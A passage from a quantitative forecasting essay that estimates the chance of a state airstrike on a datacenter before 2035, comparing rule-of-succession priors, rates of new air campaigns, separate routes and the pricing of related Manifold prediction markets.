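But 20 years may be the wrong period to use. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. If Iran's strikes on Amazon datacenters in March 2026 changed how states behave, only the 0.77 years since then count, and the same formula gives about 70%. That figure comes almost entirely from the prior, because nine months without a qualifying strike is very weak evidence that such strikes are rare. A gap that long would be likely even if they happened every three years on average.

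The prior is also a choice. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend a formula without the square root. It is meant to fix a fault in Laplace's rule of succession, which gives different answers depending on how one divides up the past. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes for a decade, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3 if the past decade counts as one trial, but 11/21 if it counts as ten yearly trials. Their formula gives 1/2 however finely one divides the decade.

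Kerman's *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* proposes a prior that gives more weight to low rates than the Jeffreys prior does. Using it changes the square root to a cube root.

| Quiet period counted | Cube root (Kerman) | Square root (Jeffreys) | No root (Sevilla and Erdil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, since commercial cloud computing began | 11% | 16% | 29% |
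| 4.8 years, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | 28% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.77 years, since Iran first hit Amazon | 56% | 70% | 91% |

Another well-known prior weights each rate by 1/λ. Publishable Stuff (2014) points out that this prior doesn't work when there have been no events, because it puts so much weight on rates near zero that the total weight is infinite.

Kerman notes that the choice of prior matters most when there are few events, and here there are none. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their formula when the record is much shorter than the period being forecast. That rules out most of the bottom row, because the record covers nine months and the forecast covers eight years.

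The essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of something unprecedented, because it starts by giving the event a 50% chance in the first period. That is a reason to prefer the left-hand columns. The essay also objects that the rule ignores changes in technology that make an event more likely over time. For datacenters, this objection supports a higher probability, since there are more of them every year and more states have drones that can reach them.

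A long record without a strike doesn't rule out much either. *First time seeing a rare event* explains the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the chance of something that has not happened in N trials at about 3/N. Twenty years without a strike are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.15 a year, which would still give a 70% chance of a strike before 2035.

Sevilla and Erdil say that forecasters should use background knowledge where they have it. The best available here is the history of raids on reactors and factories, which suggests about 0.005 peacetime strikes on datacenters a year (range 0.001 to 0.017), or a 4% chance over 8.07 years (range 1% to 13%). This estimate deserves more weight than the 16% from the Jeffreys prior because it uses what states have done to comparable targets. The 4% might still be too low, since most of that history comes from a time when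 no government cared much about datacenters.

### How many new wars, and how many reach a datacenter?

The chance of a strike can also be calculated from the number of new air campaigns:

chance = 1 − e^(−r × s × 8.07),

where r is the number of new campaigns a year and s is the share that produce a qualifying strike. One campaign a year and a share of 3% give 1 − e^(−0.242), or about 21.5%.

Past air campaigns between states support a rate of 0.5 to 2.4 campaigns a year. For the new-war reading, the relevant share is the campaigns that included a datacenter strike, which is two of the 14 since 2012 (14%) or two of the nine since 2022 (22%). The strict reading has no past cases, because no state started any of the 14 campaigns in order to destroy a datacenter. A Jeffreys prior adds half a case to both the campaigns that qualify and those that don't, which gives a share of 0.5 / 15, or about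 3%.

| New campaigns a year | Share of 1% | Share of 3% | Share of 14% | Share of 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 11% | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 8% | 21.5% | 68% | 83% |
| 1.8 | 14% | 35% | 87% | 96% |
| 2.4 | 18% | 44% | 93% | 99% |

For the strict reading, a share of 3% is probably too high. That figure comes from counting every border clash as a case where a state might have gone to war over a datacenter, but most of these states were fighting over land or militants. A share of 1% seems more reasonable and gives a probability of 4% to 18%.

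On the new-war reading, the bottom right-hand corner overstates the danger. The three borderline cases raise the rate to 2.4 campaigns a year, but none of them is known to have involved a datacenter. Including them therefore lowers the share from 22% to 17%, and the number of campaigns that involve a datacenter stays at 0.4 a year.

It is therefore simpler to count those campaigns directly. There have been two, and Sevilla and Erdil's formula for a period with S past events gives the chance of another as

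1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1).

With S = 2 and T = 15 years, the probability is 73%. If we start counting at Russia's invasion of Ukraine, we have chosen a period that begins with one of the two events, so the "+ 1" drops out. With T = 4.8, the probability is then 86%. Both figures account for the uncertainty in estimating a rate from only two cases.

The size of a war probably explains much of why some campaigns hit datacenters and others do not. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), and only a handful are known to have been datacenters. As a rough guess, suppose one target in 5,000 is a datacenter that the attacker deliberately chose. A campaign with 13,000 targets would then have a 93% chance of including at least one, while a campaign with 100 targets would have a 2% chance. On this estimate,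 one long war between well-armed countries is more likely to include such a strike than several clashes that end within a week.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a new war. War on the Rocks' *Global Risks Heating Up* (2026) reports that President Trump declared on 10 July that the ceasefire with Iran was over, and that American forces were then striking Iran every day. If that fighting were a new campaign, three of the ten campaigns since 2022 would have included a datacenter strike, because Iran hit Amazon's site in Bahrain again on 21 July. But under the legal test, the July fighting belongs to the war that began in February. Someone who disagrees would use a higher figure for the new-war reading, and would also count any Iranian strike on a datacenter if full-scale war resumes in 2027.

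Markets and forecasting groups give little reason to change the estimated rate of new campaigns. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Which country will the US strike next?* gave "None by 2030" only a 3% chance, which implies about one new target country a year for the United States alone. But only 14 people had traded on the question, and it also counts commando raids, naval bombardment and strikes on armed groups without the host government's consent. Late that month, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 34% chance, with a range of 20% to 50%, that the United States would strike Cuba by the end of July. No American air campaign against Cuba appears to have begun. One missed forecast at 34% is very little evidence about Sentinel's accuracy, but the range shows how uncertain careful forecasters can be even over two months.

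### Adding up the routes

The historical record doesn't cover some of the ways a strike could happen, such as a preventive strike against superintelligence. To include them, the table gives a separate probability for each route under the strict reading.

| Route | Reasoning | Chance before 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A limited strike on a site linked to military AI or cyberattacks | 0.05 raids on strategic sites a year, of which 11% hit a datacenter | 4% |
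| Russia hits one datacenter in a NATO country | 5% chance that it happens, 40% chance that King would count it | 2% |
| A preventive strike against superintelligence | 20% chance that a cabinet seriously considers one, 7% chance that it then goes ahead | 1.5% |
| A state bombs a datacenter on its own territory | Guess, with no useful record | 0.5% |
| Enforcement of a ban on advanced AI | Between the earlier guesses of 0.1% and 2% | 0.5% |
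| Something else | Allowance for routes that nobody has thought of | 1.5% |
| Total | | 10% |

The 7% for a preventive strike is lower because the most likely targets are in countries with nuclear weapons. Governments carried out more than twice that share of the raids on nuclear sites that they seriously considered. The 20% is much harder to defend. AI is advancing quickly enough that a cabinet could well discuss such a strike within eight years, but it might discuss only sabotage and sanctions. Doubling the 20% would add about 1.5 percentage points to the total.

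Sentinel gave a 9% chance that Iran or its allies would hit Bulgaria or Romania, both NATO members, before October 2026. That forecast included covert attacks and any kind of target. The table gives the Russian route only 5%, even over eight years, because it counts only openly military strikes on datacenters, which is a much narrower event.

The new-war reading adds wars in which a datacenter is one target among many.

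| Route | Chance that the war happens | Chance that it includes a qualifying strike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between two other countries | About four campaigns expected | 9% for each | 30% |
| A later war with Iran | 50% that the present war properly ends in time, then 40% that a new one starts | 90% | 18% |
| China attacks Taiwan | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| India and Pakistan fight again | 70% | 14% | 10% |
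| Russia and NATO go to war | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| All the strict routes | | | 10% |

These results add up to 84%, but the chance of at least one strike is lower because some futures contain more than one. If the routes were independent, the chance of no strike would be 0.70 × 0.82 × 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.90, or 39%, and the chance of at least one would be 61%.

The routes are not independent, though, because some share a cause. A more violent decade would make most of these wars more likely at once, and a sudden jump in AI capabilities could frighten governments into considering several of the strict routes. When strikes cluster in the same futures, more of the other futures have none. Suppose a calm decade and a violent one are equally likely, with every route's yearly rate 50% lower in the calm decade and 50% higher in the violent one. The chance of at least one strike then falls from 61%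 to 56%.

Other routes make each other less likely. A ban on advanced AI, for example, would make a preventive strike less likely. If Russia and NATO went to war, a Russian strike on a Polish datacenter the following week would no longer count as a strict case. This pushes the total back up towards the simple sum, because fewer futures contain strikes from more than one route.

None of this matters much for the strict reading, because the routes are so unlikely that they would rarely overlap. Treating them as independent gives 9.6% instead of 10%.

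Strikes also provoke other strikes, as Russia's attacks on Kyiv provoked Ukraine's on Yandex. Counting strikes is therefore a misleading way to estimate how often a new series of strikes begins, but this hardly affects the forecast, because a single strike would settle the question.

The author's estimate differs most from a market on the Taiwan route. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites Manifold prices of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Those prices imply roughly a 10% chance of invasion in each year after 2027. At that rate, the chance of war over eight years would be 58%, and the total for the new-war reading would rise from 61% to 71%. A 10% yearly risk seems too high for two sides that have not fought for decades, but someone who finds it reasonable should use the higher total.

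### What does a price of 68% mean?

Isaac King's market on Manifold stood at 68% on 9 May 2026. It can resolve YES because of a strike that hasn't happened yet, or because King decides that the April strike on Sharif University was enough. The price combines both:

price = a + (1 − a) × b,

where a is the chance that King counts Sharif, and b is the chance of a later strike that he counts if he rejects Sharif. With b at 30%, a price of 68% implies that a is (0.68 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 54%.

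| Chance of a later strike that counts | Implied chance that Sharif counts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 60% | 20% |

A trader who accepts the strict estimate of 10% would therefore pay 68% only if they thought King would probably accept Sharif. The author puts the chance of acceptance at about 20%, because the wording and King's comments both favour rejecting it. The bottom row suggests another explanation for the price. A trader who also puts the chance of acceptance at 20%, but expects King to count a strike in any new war that starts later, would arrive at exactly 68%.

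That trader would be assuming that King is strict about Sharif and then lenient about the next case, which isn't very consistent. If King rejects Sharif because the war had lots of other targets, he should for the same reason reject a datacenter that China hits in the third week of an invasion of Taiwan. So a rejection would also be evidence of how he would treat later strikes. Allowing for a little leniency, the author puts the chance of a later YES after a rejection at 12%. The chance that the market resolves YES is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.12, or about 30%.

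The price and the 30% are seven months apart. The market may have moved since May, because Russia, Ukraine and Iran have all hit datacenters in the meantime. Those strikes were part of existing wars, so they shouldn't change the strict estimate much, but they could easily have changed traders' minds.

### Do related markets agree?

Other markets ask similar questions, but small differences in their rules have large effects.

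| Question | Price | Traders | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airstrike on a datacenter before 2035 | 68% | 70 | May 2026 |
| AI datacenter bombed before 2027 | 7% | 3 | June 2026 |
| Datacenter attacked to oppose AI development by 2030 | 89% | 21 | April 2026 |
| Datacenter hosting AI attacked because of AI's risks by the end of 2029 | 25% | 17 | October 2025 |
| Aggression or threats between states over AI before 2030 | 59% | 10 | October 2025 |

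The 7% covered only about half a year. At the same pace, the chance over eight years would be roughly two-thirds, close to the 68%. Under Manifold's rules, missiles, bombs, artillery, drones and homemade explosives all count, and a site is an AI datacenter if credible sources report that it houses a dense cluster of AI hardware. Ukraine's October strike on Yandex's supercomputer site at Sasovo probably meets those rules. If so, an event that three traders had priced at 7% happened within about four months. This doesn't prove that the price was wrong, since unlikely things do happen, but it is a reason not to rely on it.

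The questions at 89% and 25% both concern attacks meant to oppose AI, but the one at 89% is much easier to satisfy. Its creator has said on Manifold that a mob wrecking servers with fire extinguishers would count, and so would an airstrike that missed. A cyberattack would count only if it caused physical damage, for example by making servers overheat and catch fire. Much of the 89% may also reflect bets on how the creator will rule on Sharif.

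The Manifold question priced at 25% requires more evidence. At least half of the site's computing must be for AI, and the attack must cause a day of downtime, destroy hardware or require over $50,000 in repairs. There must also be a manifesto, a statement or similar proof that the attackers wanted to limit AI's risks, which can include job losses and threats to privacy. The price therefore mostly reflects the chance of an attack by activists or terrorists and has almost no bearing on a military airstrike.

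Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* is the market closest to the fear behind a preventive strike. It copies a question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and asks whether one state will attack or threaten another explicitly because of the other's progress in AI. A conditional threat such as "do X or we will attack" counts if it comes from a head of state, a senior minister or a military leader. Purely hypothetical threats and promises to respond to an attack don't count. The November threat by Iran's security chief would not count, because he tied it to new American strikes.

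Making a threat is much easier than carrying out an airstrike, so the chance of bombing could be very small even if the 59% probability of a threat is accurate. For example, if 5% of such threats led to a strike on a datacenter, the chance of a strike would be about 3%.

### How much are these prices worth?

On its page for *Will there be a terrorist attack against OpenAI before 2027?*, Manifold claims that its prices are accurate to within 4 percentage points on average. This means that about 66% to 74% of questions priced at 70% resolve YES. But an average over thousands of questions can hide large errors in a few lightly traded ones, and it can't yet include questions that end in 2035.

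By May 2026, the 70 traders on King's market had bet a total of only 7,400 mana, Manifold's play money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power, in which several thousand people had invested $6 million. Traders on King's market can win only play money, so they have less reason to spend a weekend checking facts than traders in a market like that.

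One person can also change the price a lot in a thin market. Suppose an automated trader holds 1,000 YES shares and 1,000 NO shares, prices them at 50% each, and keeps the product of the two numbers constant, which is roughly how Manifold works. If someone spends 1,000 mana on YES, the automated trader is left with 2,000 NO shares and 500 YES shares, and the price of YES rises to 2,000 / 2,500, or 80%. Real trades have been about this large. Kingfisher, who argued that Sharif should settle both questions, bought 1,000 mana of YES in the market now at 89%, about a third of all the trading there. In King's market, Kingfisher sold 928 mana of YES, about an eighth of the trading there.

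Other markets barely move. Manifold's market on aggression over AI stood at 59% in both September and October 2025, with the same ten traders and 640 mana of bets, so nobody seems to have traded in between. A price like that reflects what the last trader thought, possibly long ago.

Pricing errors last longer in markets that take years to resolve. Suppose a trader in May 2026 was sure that the true chance in King's market was 50% rather than the market's 68%. A NO share cost 0.32 and was worth 0.50 on average, a gain of 56%. Over more than eight and a half years, that is only about 5% a year, and a good trader could earn more mana on questions that end next week. YES traders also get paid as soon as King decides that a strike counts, while NO traders have to wait until 2035 unless they can sell. This difference in waiting time probably makes the price somewhat too high.

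A market with few traders can be right. Manifold's *Will US strike Iran by end of 2027?* stood at 71% in early 2026 with 13 traders, and the United States attacked on 28 February. But that question had clear rules, and newspapers were reporting the military build-up every day. King's market depends on how one person will interpret a sentence, and its 70 traders have no special knowledge of how that person will read it. The price is best treated as weak evidence that some people read the question leniently, and it gives almost no reason to raise the strict estimate.

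### The estimates, and what should change them

The strict methods give 4% from past raids on strategic sites, 16% from the absence of such strikes so far, 4% to 18% from new wars, and 10% from the separate routes. A central estimate of 10%, with a range of 4% to 20%, fits all of these. Less strict versions give 43% to 86% from new wars, after removing double-counting, and 56% to 61% from the routes. The central estimate for these is 60%, towards the low end, because only two campaigns support the higher figures and both were unusually large wars.

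New evidence can be put through the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose a head of government publicly named a rival's datacenter and demanded that it shut down. If that would happen before 30% of strict strikes, but also in 10% of futures without one, the new estimate would be

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 25%.

It should rise less if the target belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, because such threats are more likely to be bluffs.

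A final peace with Iran would end the present war, so the new-war estimate would have to include any later one. If the chance of a later war stayed at 40%, the total from the routes would rise from 61% to 69%, even though the world had become safer. A forecaster who thought the agreement would hold should lower the 40%.

If no strike qualifies by the end of 2030, half the period will be gone. With the yearly rates unchanged, the strict estimate should then fall to about 5% and the new-war estimate to about 37%. All the figures in the table are the author's estimates.

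| Forecast | Estimate | Range | Assumption that matters most | What should raise it | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reading | 10% | 4% to 20% | Whether states start treating datacenters like the reactors and factories they have raided in peacetime | A leader demands that a named datacenter shut down (to about 25%), or a cabinet approves plans to bomb one (to about 20% to 25%) | No strike by the end of 2030 (to about 5%) |
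| New-war reading, from December 2026 | 60% | 40% to 85% | Whether the high rate of new wars since 2022 continues | China attacks Taiwan (to about 80%), or a long war begins between two other well-armed states (to about 75%) | Several new wars end without a datacenter strike (to about 50%), or none begins by 2030 (to about 35%) |
| Broad reading, next strike | 99% | 97% to nearly 100% | Whether the war in Ukraine continues for even a few more weeks | Another confirmed strike (settles it) | Lasting ceasefires in both current wars before the next strike (to about 60%) |
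| King's market resolves YES | 30% | 12% to 65% | Whether King counts Sharif | King accepts a strike from an existing war (to nearly 100%) | King rejects Sharif (to about 12%) |
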